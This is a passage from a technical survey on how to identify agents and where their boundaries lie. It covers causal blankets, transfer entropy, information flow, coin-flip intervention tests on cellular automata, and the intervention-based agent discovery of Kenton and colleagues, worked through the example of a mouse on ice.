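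The opposite problem occurs when a boundary's trajectory determines the complete state of the system, as the recording of a single Lorenz variable can. No uncertainty then remains on either side, so inside and outside are independent given that trajectory, wherever the analyst draws the boundary. As with infiltration, the analyst should report how much uncertainty about the environment was left.

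### Causal blankets

Conditioning on a whole trajectory also needs far more data than a per-step test, since four binary boundary variables recorded for ten steps have about a trillion possible trajectories. Rosas and colleagues' causal blankets keep only the features of the past that help with prediction.

The causal blanket construction starts from a system already divided into an agent X and an environment Y. Two possible pasts of the environment go into the same group if they give the same probabilities for the agent's next state, whatever the agent's own past. The value of the sensory variable S is the group that contains the environment's actual past. Grouping the agent's pasts by their effect on predictions of the environment gives the active variable A. The causal blanket is the pair (S, A). Statisticians call each part a minimal sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything relevant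 to the prediction and nothing else.

The cell responds only to whether a nutrient is at one of its two higher levels, so the four levels fall into two groups. S therefore has the same two values as the receptor, even if nobody recorded the receptor. Like a factored space, S does not show which physical part carries the influence.

The construction doesn't require a steady state, and it allows the next state to depend on the distant past. It also works for the XOR boundary. If the analyst counts b as part of the agent, predicting its first value requires s as well as z, so s, the parent that Beck and Ramstead's argument left out, becomes the sensory variable.

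Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. The existence of a causal blanket is therefore no evidence that X is an agent. To judge how well the division works, they use integrated information, a measure of how far the system is from being two parts that evolve separately:

Φ = I(X′; Y′ | pasts of X and Y) + TE(A → Y) + TE(S → X)

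The transfer entropies (TE) measure the influence that passes through the blanket. The remaining term measures any dependence between the two next states that the blanket doesn't capture. Suppose a fresh coin flip sets both X and Y at each step. Neither variable's past helps predict the next flip, so S and A are constant, but X and Y share 1 bit at every step. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a system where the remaining term is large is poorly described as an agent exchanging inputs and outputs with an environment.

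Slow sampling can also make the missed term large, because influence that crosses between two samples looks simultaneous. An analyst can check for this by shortening the sampling interval and seeing whether the term shrinks.

Rosas and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that if the missed term is always zero, the trajectories of X and Y are independent given the blanket's trajectory. This also requires an assumption about starting states. Suppose X and Y are copies of the same coin flip and never change. Each variable's current state fully determines its next state, so the blanket is constant and every term in Φ is zero, but X and Y still share 1 bit of information.

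In a deterministic system, the missed term can't help an analyst choose between candidate agents. If X and Y together make up the complete state, their pasts determine both next states, so the term is zero for every way of dividing the state into X and Y.

The blanket can also omit a real influence. Suppose an environment alternates between 0 and 1 and a cell copies it one step later. The environment completely controls the cell, but S is constant because the cell's own past already predicts its next state. Rosas and colleagues warn that their method supports claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the system is fully observed. Full observation is not sufficient, however, because this example is fully observed and S still omits the environment's influence.

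### Following an agent that moves

Causal blankets require the division between agent and environment to be specified in advance, which is hard when the agent moves. Eisenstat's argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* is based on this difficulty.

In a causal graph with a node for every location at every moment, a Markov blanket is usually defined as a set of nodes that the analyst picks without using their values. If an agent stays still, or moves in a known direction at a known speed, the analyst can draw a tube through space and time that contains the agent and nothing else. But if the agent turns left at a red light and right at a green one, a tube that covers both routes always includes an empty one, and a tube that covers only one misses the agent whenever it takes the other.

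Knowing which way the agent went does not help identify the blanket, because the blanket is a property of the distribution, not of a particular outcome. The analyst could use a graph in which a single node represents the agent wherever it goes, but building that graph requires identifying the agent first.

Wentworth's reply avoids the tube by letting the blanket be any random variable, such as the temperature and lighting at the agent's skin, wherever the skin is. He then questioned his own reply, because anyone who knows which variable is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since a person can know the skin's temperature without knowing its location. This is true of the variable's value, but defining the variable still requires a rule for locating skin, which already involves recognising agents.

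Leaving the location out of the blanket can also make the inside and outside conditionally dependent. After the turn, the agent may remember which way it went, and the state of the outside world also reflects which side the agent is on. If the skin's present temperature and lighting don't reveal the side, the inside and outside share 1 bit given the blanket. The blanket then needs to include either the location or the skin's trajectory, which records the colour of the light.

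Demski and Wentworth did not settle how such a blanket could have inputs and outputs. In a cut of a causal graph, the arrows show which boundary variables respond to the environment and which act on it. Skin temperature, defined as a function of many possible locations, has no arrows of its own in the physical graph. Another participant in the discussion suggested building a higher-level causal model in which changing a variable corresponds to some change in the physical state. For skin temperature, every physical way of warming the skin by one degree would have to give the same result in the higher-level model, but sunburn and fever would probably give different results.

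### Detecting a moving boundary

Beck and Ramstead use an algorithm to try to find a moving boundary from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the position and velocity of each ball in a toy. They accept that blankets are too common to pick out objects, so they look for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

The algorithm assumes that three short lists of hidden variables, s, b and z, summarise the environment, the boundary and the object. In the version they tested, each list's next value is a weighted sum of present values plus noise. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, writes out the pattern of permitted weights:

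| Next value of | Can depend on s | Can depend on b | Can depend on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boundary, b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Object, z | No | Yes | Yes |

Every element also has a label at each moment that assigns it to the environment, the boundary or the object. The label determines which list of hidden variables generates the element's measurements. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot go from environment to object without first belonging to the boundary. Each label can have several "roles", so burned and unburned fuse, for example, can both count as environment even though they behave differently.

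Nobody can observe the hidden variables or the labels, and calculating their exact joint probabilities would be too expensive. The algorithm therefore uses variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one and improves it in steps:

1. Estimate the labels, using the current estimates of the hidden variables.
2. Estimate the hidden variables over the whole trajectory, using the new labels.
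3. Repeat these two steps, then update the weights and other parameters.
4. Start again until the score stops improving or the run ends.

The score, called the evidence lower bound, rises with better fit and falls with greater complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training from at least ten starting points for each system and kept the result with the highest score.

The first test system was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. The boundary contained balls only during the brief collisions and was otherwise empty. In the algorithm's second most common solution, the stationary balls formed the boundary, with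 the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other.

Beck and Ramstead point out that both solutions match ways people see the toy. But the solutions give different boundaries for the same mechanics, so the physics alone does not determine the boundary the algorithm finds.

The burning fuse is a more impressive case, because critics had argued that a flame cannot have a Markov blanket when its material keeps changing. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames, recording temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along the fuse. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary, and the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, its object label disappeared. Some runs instead labelled the burned section as the object, but these scored lower.

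The labels follow the flame well, but the hidden variables don't divide the information the way their names suggest. The flame's position was mainly in the environment's variables, while the object's variables tracked the heat released.

For the Lorenz equations, the only element was a moving point. The algorithm labelled it "object" while it circled on one side of the attractor, "environment" while it circled on the other, and "boundary" as it crossed between them. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a phase transition. With only one element, there is never an inside and an outside at the same time, so the labels describe modes of behaviour rather than a boundary around anything.

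The simulated cell came from Particle Lenia, in which particles attract and repel one another. The particles started out disordered, then formed a nucleus and a membrane that later grew rotating, tail-like structures. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the disordered particles, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. These divisions follow visible changes in the simulation, but the algorithm labelled the membrane as a new object when its behaviour changed, so anyone tracking one cell through its development would have to join the labels afterwards.

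Beck and Ramstead judged these results by their scores and by how well they matched human intuition. They didn't measure whether the inside and outside were independent. The model doesn't guarantee this, because the table of weights lets both sides drive the boundary. An analyst who needs independence could prevent any one boundary variable from depending on both s and z, refit the model, and compare the scores.

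A rule that uses the data to locate a boundary can affect any later test of that boundary. Pearson first outlined the Gray–Scott spots with a method that draws each edge relative to neighbouring spots. When Pearson instead used a fixed concentration threshold and separated touching spots afterwards, the partial correlation between inside and outside weakened from −0.19 to −0.07. The size of this correlation therefore depended heavily on how Pearson drew the edges, but conditioning on the flow still raised the total dependence, from 0.12 to 0.21 bits, so the main finding held.

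Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the algorithm is also unreliable for prediction. Its linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data its label probabilities soon drift towards fixed values that don't depend on the system's state.

Possati adapts the algorithm to product design by adding a penalty for boundaries that don't meet a designer's requirements. With completely uninformative data, the requirements alone determine which kind of boundary the algorithm finds. This suits a designer who wants a cup that works, but someone looking for an agent should check how much the result depends on the number of objects, the number of roles and the other settings chosen in advance.

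## Measuring influence across a boundary by intervention

The blanket tests in the last two sections use data from systems that nobody disturbs. Such data can show no sign of an influence, even if the analyst records every variable. Suppose two bits, X and Y, swap values at every step, so that X′ = Y and Y′ = X. If they start equal, each bit keeps its value forever. Knowing X is then enough to predict X′, so I(X′;Y|X) is zero. But X′ is a copy of Y, so flipping Y always flips X′.

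The data would be the same if each bit copied itself. No statistical test of the data could distinguish these two systems, but a randomised intervention can. Suppose the experimenter flips Y only if a fair coin lands heads. X′ then carries 1 bit of information about the coin if the bits swap values, and none if each bit copies itself. The coin supplies the uncertainty that the system lacks, so the method works even if the experimenter knows its complete state.

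### Transfer entropy

The quantity I(X′;Y|X) is the simplest form of transfer entropy from Y to X. The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), introduced transfer entropy because mutual information, even with a time lag, can't separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common past. His measure compares two predictions of X′, one from X's past alone and one from the pasts of both X and Y:

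TE(Y → X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log₂ [ p(x′|x, y) / p(x′|x) ]

Here x and y can each stand for several past values.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a lattice of 100 variables in which each variable influences only the next one. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, whereas lagged mutual information was sometimes positive in both directions. At a coupling strength of about 0.18, the lattice settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring variables then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considers zero correct because the lattice no longer produces or exchanges information.

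Zero transfer entropy would mislead someone looking for leaks in a boundary. Each variable still takes 18% of its input from its neighbour, so changing the neighbour would generally change what happens next. As with the swapping bits, the zero means only that the source adds nothing to the prediction.

Transfer entropy from one process to another can also be positive when the first doesn't influence the second. In a recording of a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing rate than in the other direction, but he noted that both could be responding to a common external trigger.

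### Information flow

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) starts from the way hydrologists track water, by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain. The equivalent for information is to inject noise unrelated to anything in the system and see where it appears. The analogy is imperfect because amounts of information don't add up the way amounts of water do, so Ay and Polani define their measure through interventions on a causal graph.

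For the two bits, the information flow from Y to X′ while holding X fixed is

Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) p(x′|do(x), do(y)) log₂ [ p(x′|do(x), do(y)) / q(x′|do(x)) ]

where q(x′|do(x)) is the average of p(x′|do(x), do(y)) over the values of Y, weighted by p(y|do(x)). The formula has the same form as transfer entropy, but the experimenter sets X and Y instead of observing them.

This changes the result for the swapping bits because of the term p(y|do(x)). Observing X reveals Y, since the two have been equal from the start. Setting X leaves Y alone, so if the bits were equally likely to start as 0 or 1, Y still has a probability of 1/2 for each value. X′ then equals whatever value the experimenter gives Y, and the flow is 1 bit. For bits that copy themselves, the flow is zero. (Ay and Polani's own example starts the bits at opposite values and compares swapping with a system in which each bit inverts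 itself.)

Information flow can also detect influences that cancel each other. Suppose two variables each copy a fair coin, and a third is the XOR of the two copies. The third is always 0, so the total flow from the coin to it is zero. If the experimenter holds one copy fixed, the coin affects the third variable through the other copy, and the flow is 1 bit.

Ay and Polani prove that information flow can be positive only if some directed path leads from source to recipient without passing through a variable the experimenter holds fixed. This avoids the collider problem described in the previous section, because setting the boundary, unlike observing it, doesn't make the two sides dependent.

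An analyst who can't intervene can sometimes approximate the information flow by calculating transfer entropy with a short past. For the cellular automaton rule 54, the information flow was 0.523 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko found a far lower transfer entropy when they conditioned on 16 past states of the cell, but conditioning on only one gave 0.521 bits. The longer past lowers the result because it already predicts most of what the neighbour would otherwise have added. The approximation fails if the data lack crucial combinations of states. For example, the swapping bits never differ, so their transfer entropy is zero even with the shortest past.

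Information flow still depends on how the source varies naturally. If someone knows from the log that Y is 0, then p(y|do(x)) puts all its weight on one value and the flow is zero too.

### Two runs and a fair coin

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, October 2026) avoids this by including a coin flip in its definition. The context is everything fixed before the intervention, including the system's present state and its update rule. The experimenter flips a fair coin to set a bit U, then replaces a source bit z with z XOR U, which leaves z unchanged if U is 0 and flips it if U is 1. The score for a recipient R is I(U;R), the information R gives about U.

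If R is binary and the system is deterministic, the score is always 0 or 1 bit. The score equals H(R) − H(R|U), and H(R|U) is zero because the context and the coin together determine R. If the flip doesn't change R, H(R) is also zero. If the flip changes R, the fair coin makes R's two values equally likely, so H(R) is 1 bit. The experimenter therefore needs only two runs for each context and doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

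Adding up the scores of different recipients doesn't give the amount of information transmitted. If a flip changes 50 cells, together they still reveal only the one bit in the coin. LuValle and colleagues therefore report averages, which measure how widely the effect of a flip spreads.

They apply the test to a ring of cells divided into a focal region (the candidate agent) and an environment:

| Measure | Where the experimenter flips a cell | What the experimenter counts |
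|---|---|---|
| Outward influence | Focal region | Changed environment cells over the next 32 steps |
| Inward influence | Environment, within five cells of the boundary | Changed focal cells over the next 32 steps |
| Retained influence | Focal region, with the environment clamped | Changed focal cells during steps 17 to 32 |

A change can spread by at most one cell per step, so each count is a fraction of the cells the change could have reached by then.

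The clamped run distinguishes a change that persists inside the focal region from one that leaves and comes back. After every update, the experimenter resets all the environment cells to their values from the undisturbed run. The focal region then receives the same input as in that run, so any remaining difference must have persisted inside.

Clamping can raise or lower the share of reachable focal cells that differ. With rule 30 in the focal region and rule 45 outside, 44% differed in the late steps of the open run and 39% in the clamped run. With rule 45 inside and rule 2 outside, the shares were 17% and 27%, so the environment's reaction was suppressing the change in that case. A system that repairs damage would erase the flip, so high retention is not a sign of self-maintenance.

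### The study of 2,000 rule pairs

The ring had 10 focal cells, which followed one elementary rule, and 200 environment cells, which followed another. An elementary rule gives a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The 256 elementary rules form 65,536 ordered pairs, of which LuValle and colleagues sampled 2,000. For each pair they ran 16 random starting states for 64 steps, then flipped each of the 10 focal cells and 10 of the environment cells in separate runs. In total they simulated 640,000 open and 320,000 clamped runs.

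The coupling score combines the three measures as retained × (outward + inward) and can range from 0 to 2. It was positive for 1,625 pairs and zero for 375, with a median of 0.004 and a mean of 0.023. Among the pairs with positive coupling, inward influence was stronger in 900 and outward influence in 725. The scores were repeatable, with a rank correlation of 0.975 between those from one half of the starting states and those from the other.

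More detailed runs, with 128 starting states each, show how the measures can come apart:

| Rules | Outward | Inward | Retained | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 inside, 18 outside | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.416 | 0.259 |
| 110 inside, 60 outside | 0.026 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.057 |
| 250 inside, 30 outside | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 204 everywhere (each cell copies itself) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 170 everywhere (each cell copies its right-hand neighbour) | Above 0 | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |

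Coupling can't locate a boundary. When LuValle and colleagues ran rule 30 on every cell of a ring, ten arbitrary cells had a coupling of 0.278, higher than any of the six mixed pairs they studied in detail. Like the empty patches that passed earlier tests, these cells are not distinct from their surroundings.

### Noise and repeated seeds

Comparing two runs that differ in U can overstate the influence of U in a noisy system. Suppose R = U XOR N, where N is a fair coin flip independent of U. R is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of U, so I(U;R) is zero. But if both runs use the same value of N, their results always differ, and the paired test gives 1 bit. If N is instead 1 with probability 0.1, I(U;R) is 0.53 bits and the paired test still gives 1 bit.

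This is an easy mistake to make in a simulation, because programmers often rerun a program with the same random seed to keep everything else equal. That makes the noise part of the context. The paired test then correctly shows that the mechanism uses the source bit, but it doesn't show that someone without the noise values could learn about the source from R. To measure that, the experimenter has to draw fresh noise for every run and compare the distributions of R with and without the flip.

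### What successful regulation requires

LuValle and colleagues also ask how these measures relate to agency, and prove two results about a simple task. In the task, a fair coin sets a challenge, a sensor records it, the controller chooses an action, and the action produces a response. The controller succeeds when the response matches the challenge.

If the controller fails with probability ε < 1/2, each of the three links in this chain must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Someone who sees the response can guess the challenge with error probability ε, so at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about the challenge remain, and the response carries at least 1 − h(ε) bits about it. Later steps in a chain can't restore information that an earlier step lost, so the same bound applies to every link. For example, a controller that succeeds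 nine times in ten needs at least 0.53 bits at each link.

This minimum applies only if the challenge is unpredictable, no single response works every time, and no other route connects challenge to response. A thick shell that protects against every threat works without information about which threat is present. The proof also assumes a one-way chain, so it doesn't directly cover feedback controllers, whose actions change what their sensors register next.

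The second result is that a controller can meet the minimum and still usually fail. LuValle and colleagues compared a normal controller with an inverting one, which always takes the opposite action. In both, the sensor and the final response each had a 10% error rate, and the internal link had a 5% error rate. Inverting a bit loses no information, so both controllers carried 0.53 bits through the sensor, 0.71 through the internal link and 0.53 through the final response. Over 100,000 challenges, the normal controller succeeded 78.8% of the time and the inverting one 21.2%. A third controller that acted at random succeeded about half the time.

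To tell these controllers apart, an experimenter has to measure the outcome as well as the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, do this by scrambling the correlations between a system and its environment and checking whether the system survives less well. They measure survival by how low the entropy of the system's states remains. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean would make little difference to their survival after an hour. Birds that remember where they have hidden food would be more likely to die within a year if moved to another part of the forest, so their information about the environment has positive value. The value is negative for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, as it would be for the inverting controller.

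Flipping a variable changes its value but not the mechanisms, so it can't show whether the inverting controller would change its policy if someone reversed the task.

### Choosing the partition, the contexts and the flips

In all these methods, someone must choose which variables belong to the candidate agent, and that choice can affect the result. With rule 45 inside and rule 2 outside, inward influence was stronger when the focal region had six cells, and outward influence was stronger when it had twenty. Changing the region's size also changed which cells followed which rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing a boundary around a fixed system. LuValle and colleagues propose testing many partitions of the same system and measuring how far the results agree, but they haven't done so. They point out that the results would also agree perfectly for an inert system.

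Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a better reply, which is to search for the partition, timescale and starting distribution that maximise the information a system needs to survive. This could identify agents automatically, and it should exclude most empty patches, because scrambling would barely affect their survival. The mixed automata would be a good test of any such search, because the experimenter knows exactly where the rule changes. A ring of 210 cells has 43,890 contiguous regions, few enough to try them all. The experimenter should then retest the best-scoring region on new starting states.

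The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the contexts tested. In rule 54, a cell's next state is its present state XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour), so flipping the left neighbour has an effect only when the right neighbour is 0. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the right neighbour was 1 would conclude that the left neighbour has no influence. If the experimenter randomises two bits at once, analysing each bit separately can also miss joint effects, such as the XOR relations described earlier.

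In a noiseless system, though, a single pair of runs with different outcomes proves that the source can influence the recipient, whatever contexts the experimenter left out. A finding of no influence is reliable only if the experimenter tried enough contexts. For direct influence between neighbouring cells, trying them all is easy because the other two cells have only four combinations. The size of an average influence still depends on how the analyst weights the contexts, so the earlier dispute over distributions applies here too.

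### Flipping into states the system never reaches

If X and Y start out equal, they never differ until an experimenter flips one of them. The entire 1 bit of flow therefore comes from a state that the system would not have reached on its own. Ay and Polani give an example of two systems that behave differently only in such states. In both systems, X and Y copy a fair coin. In the first, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is random when they differ. Since X and Y always agree without intervention, the two systems produce identical data, but the flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second.

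*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that measures of this kind perturb the system, so it is unclear how well they describe what happens when nobody intervenes. The paper proposes a measure that needs no perturbation. But a measure calculated only from the undisturbed probabilities would give swapping bits and self-copying bits the same value. Telling them apart would require separate information about the mechanisms. Lizier and Prokopenko faced this problem when they tested whether a cell two places away had a direct effect. Rule 54 never produced some of the combinations they needed, so they had to use the rule itself.

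Whether unreached states should count depends on the claim. If the claim is that a boundary would hold under attack or after an accident, those are the states to test. If it concerns normal operation, a gentler intervention is to give the system an environment taken from another run, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert move their birds. Each part is then in a state it does reach, although the combination may be new. Some new combinations are unavoidable, because an experimenter can separate the effects of two variables that always agree only by making them disagree.

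*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) similarly measures the strength of an arrow in a causal graph. It compares the ordinary distribution with the one that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the recipient an independent input with the same frequencies. For the swapping bits, the strength is 1 bit.

### Intervening in a closed world

The last difficulty is that a closed deterministic world has no outside from which anyone could intervene. In the epilogue to *Causality* (2009), Pearl accepts that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". He answers that scientists almost never model the whole universe. They study one piece and treat the rest as background, and an intervention is a change to the piece that comes from the background.

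Rovelli's *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) makes the same point without a human experimenter. A meteorite hitting the moon counts as an intervention on the moon's surface, because we study the surface and disregard the dynamics that brought the meteorite there. *Quantum causal modelling* (2015) likewise allows a person, a device or nature to intervene, as long as the intervention is set independently of the variables in the model.

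This reply works, but it makes causation depend on the partition. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand. The moving hand changes the angle of a light ray if we study the object in front of the person, but the light ray makes the hand move if we study the brain.

A flip also breaks the world's laws at one moment. The swapping rule never changes whether the bits are equal, but a flip does, so no lawful trajectory contains one. Someone running a simulation can still compare the futures with and without the flip, since both obey the laws from that moment on. This comparison holds the past fixed, but Rovelli points out that the laws equally allow us to hold the future fixed and ask how the past would have differed.

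Rovelli's example is a stone that falls into a pond. Without the stone, and with the same past, the pond would have stayed calm. Without the stone but with the same ripples afterwards, the water would have had to be moving beforehand in just the right way to produce them. The laws of mechanics permit both cases, but only the second seems absurd, because we know that ponds settle down over time. Rovelli concludes that causes precede their effects because entropy was lower in the past. The swapping bits have no tendency to settle down, so the experimenter's decision to hold the past fixed is the only reason to say that the flip affected the future.

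An experimenter who is part of the world faces a further problem, because the coin's result also follows from the starting state. Pearl defends randomised trials on the grounds that a coin toss is, as far as anyone can measure, unaffected by the other variables in the study. In a deterministic world, this is an assumption about the starting state, and a shared random seed can violate it here too. It is still a much weaker assumption than assuming a probability distribution over every variable in the world.

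## Identifying agents by changing how the world works

If someone reversed the inverting controller's task, the controller would start to succeed, but only by luck, because its rule would be the same as before. An experimenter can test whether a system acts for the sake of a result by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether its rule changes too. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

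A firm is an agent because it will probably change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the flow as well as any valve, but it is not an agent because it would not change shape in a wider pipe.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

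Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| p | q | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |

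An informed mouse will therefore change its rule if someone moves the cheese so that q falls to 0.1, or makes the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. Moving q only to 0.6 does not change the best choice, so an experimenter who tried only small changes could fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value in every episode. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its parents. The mechanism variable for X is p, the one for U is q, and the one for D is the mouse's rule. A mechanised causal model includes both kinds of variable and allows arrows between mechanisms, which here run from p and q to the mouse's rule. Mechanism arrows can form cycles, as when two players each respond to the other's strategy, but object-level arrows cannot.

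Picking up the mouse and putting it in the left square is an object-level intervention. It affects one episode, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Moving the cheese is a mechanism intervention, which has to last enough episodes for the mouse to learn about it. After the mouse has finished learning, the experimenter measures its rule by watching many more episodes.

### The three algorithms

The first algorithm finds the arrows by leave-one-out discovery. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, including the mechanisms, and changes the first variable. There is an arrow if the distribution of the second variable changes for at least one setting of the others.

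The same algorithm then works out why the mouse's rule responds to p and q. The experimenter repeats the tests after cutting some object-level arrows, using mechanism interventions so that the mouse can learn about the cuts:

- **Cutting X → U** makes the chance of getting cheese the same in both squares. The rule then stops responding to p, so the mouse's position matters to it only as a way to reach the cheese.
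- **Cutting D → X** makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The rule then stops responding to q, so it responded before only because the choice could make a difference.

A mechanism arrow is "terminal" if the response remains when the experimenter cuts the source variable off from its own effects, and disappears when the experimenter cuts the responding variable off from its effects. The arrow from q to the rule is terminal (U has no effects to cut), but the arrow from p is not.

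The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility. All others are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable. The labelled graph is called a game graph.

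The third algorithm translates a game graph back into a mechanised one. For each decision D and each other variable V, it adds an imaginary parent to V and uses d-separation to check whether that parent could affect the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and its parents. If so, it draws an arrow from V's mechanism to D's decision rule. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and D can affect it without going through another utility. The printed pseudocode leaves out the requirement that V be a utility, although the text includes it. Without that requirement, the algorithm would wrongly label the mouse's position as a utility.

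### What the proofs assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent | Two agents with a shared utility look like one |
| Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention | A poor learner may not respond at all |
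| Agents always break ties between equally good rules in the same way | A mouse that switches for no reason seems to be responding to the intervention |
| Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows | The algorithm labels something else as a decision |
| The experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents | The experimenter may be unable to make the change that would reveal an agent |

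They also prove that translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back returns the original only if no mechanisms except decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

The first assumption excludes some important cases. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Both have the same utility, so the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The algorithm also fails if two agents can each affect only the other's utility. One agent may choose its rule to influence the other's, but the algorithm can label that agent's decision as a chance variable because no object-level path leads from the decision to the agent's own utility.

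Optimal adaptation is a demanding requirement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that are told which local intervention is in force. If such an agent responds nearly optimally to every one, then in almost all the models the theorem covers, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment that matter to its utility. Few real systems adapt that well, but Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the method still detects a decision: the model must include the utility or a step on the way to it, and some available intervention must change the agent's policy. Under these conditions, the method may also produce false positives.

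### Why the method does not need observational faithfulness

Suppose the mouse never slips and the cheese is always on the right, so that p and q are both 1. An informed mouse always goes right and finds the cheese. D, X and U never vary, so every conditional mutual information between them is zero and a blanket test is useless. But if the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the mouse will learn to go left. Leave-one-out discovery works here because the experimenter supplies the variation.

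Cancelling routes are not a problem either, because holding all other variables fixed blocks every indirect route. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation, and note that this makes their graphs faithful by construction.

However, the lemma that leave-one-out discovery always finds the correct graph has an exception. As in the noisy example from the previous section, a test that compares distributions misses the arrow from W to V if V is the XOR of W and an unrecorded fair coin flip. It also misses the arrow D → X in the mouse example if p = 0.5, because the mouse's choice then doesn't change the distribution of its position. The full procedure still finds this arrow because it also tries other values of p. An experimenter who can't change the mechanism would have to record the coin flip or repeat the experiment with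 the same flip.

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) states the assumption a method like this needs. If one variable directly affects another and interventions have blocked every indirect route, changing the first must change the distribution of the second. In linear models, this holds as long as no direct effect is zero. The assumption allows effects along different routes to cancel exactly, but it excludes the XOR example.

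Mazaheri and colleagues' algorithm also needs far fewer experiments than leave-one-out discovery. With 20 binary variables, leave-one-out discovery tests 380 ordered pairs, each under 2¹⁸ settings of the other variables, or about 100 million combinations. The algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone to find everything downstream of it. It then tests each possible arrow once while holding the recipient's other possible parents fixed, which takes at most 190 tests. This reduction depends on using only one setting per variable and on having no cycles or hidden common causes. The method can therefore handle the object-level part of a mechanised model, but not two strategies that respond to each other.

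In simulations with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, the algorithm made about 4 errors per graph when interventions were strong and could set as many variables at once as needed. When interventions shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise, the algorithm did no better than methods that use conditional independence. If the experimenter can set only one variable at a time, interventions alone can't distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra arrow from A to C.

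### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't change, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. Kennaway's simulated controller would fail in the same way if someone reversed the effect of its output. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

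The same applies to most policies learned from rewards through reinforcement learning. If the policy is frozen after training, moving the cheese does not change it. Retraining it in the altered world would change it, so the training process and the policy together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

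Including the training process also makes the test harder to run, because the experimenter has to retrain the policy for every change to the environment. This is easy for a three-square world, expensive for a large AI system and usually impossible for an evolved organism. In that last case, the experimenter could only argue about how the organism would have evolved in a different environment.

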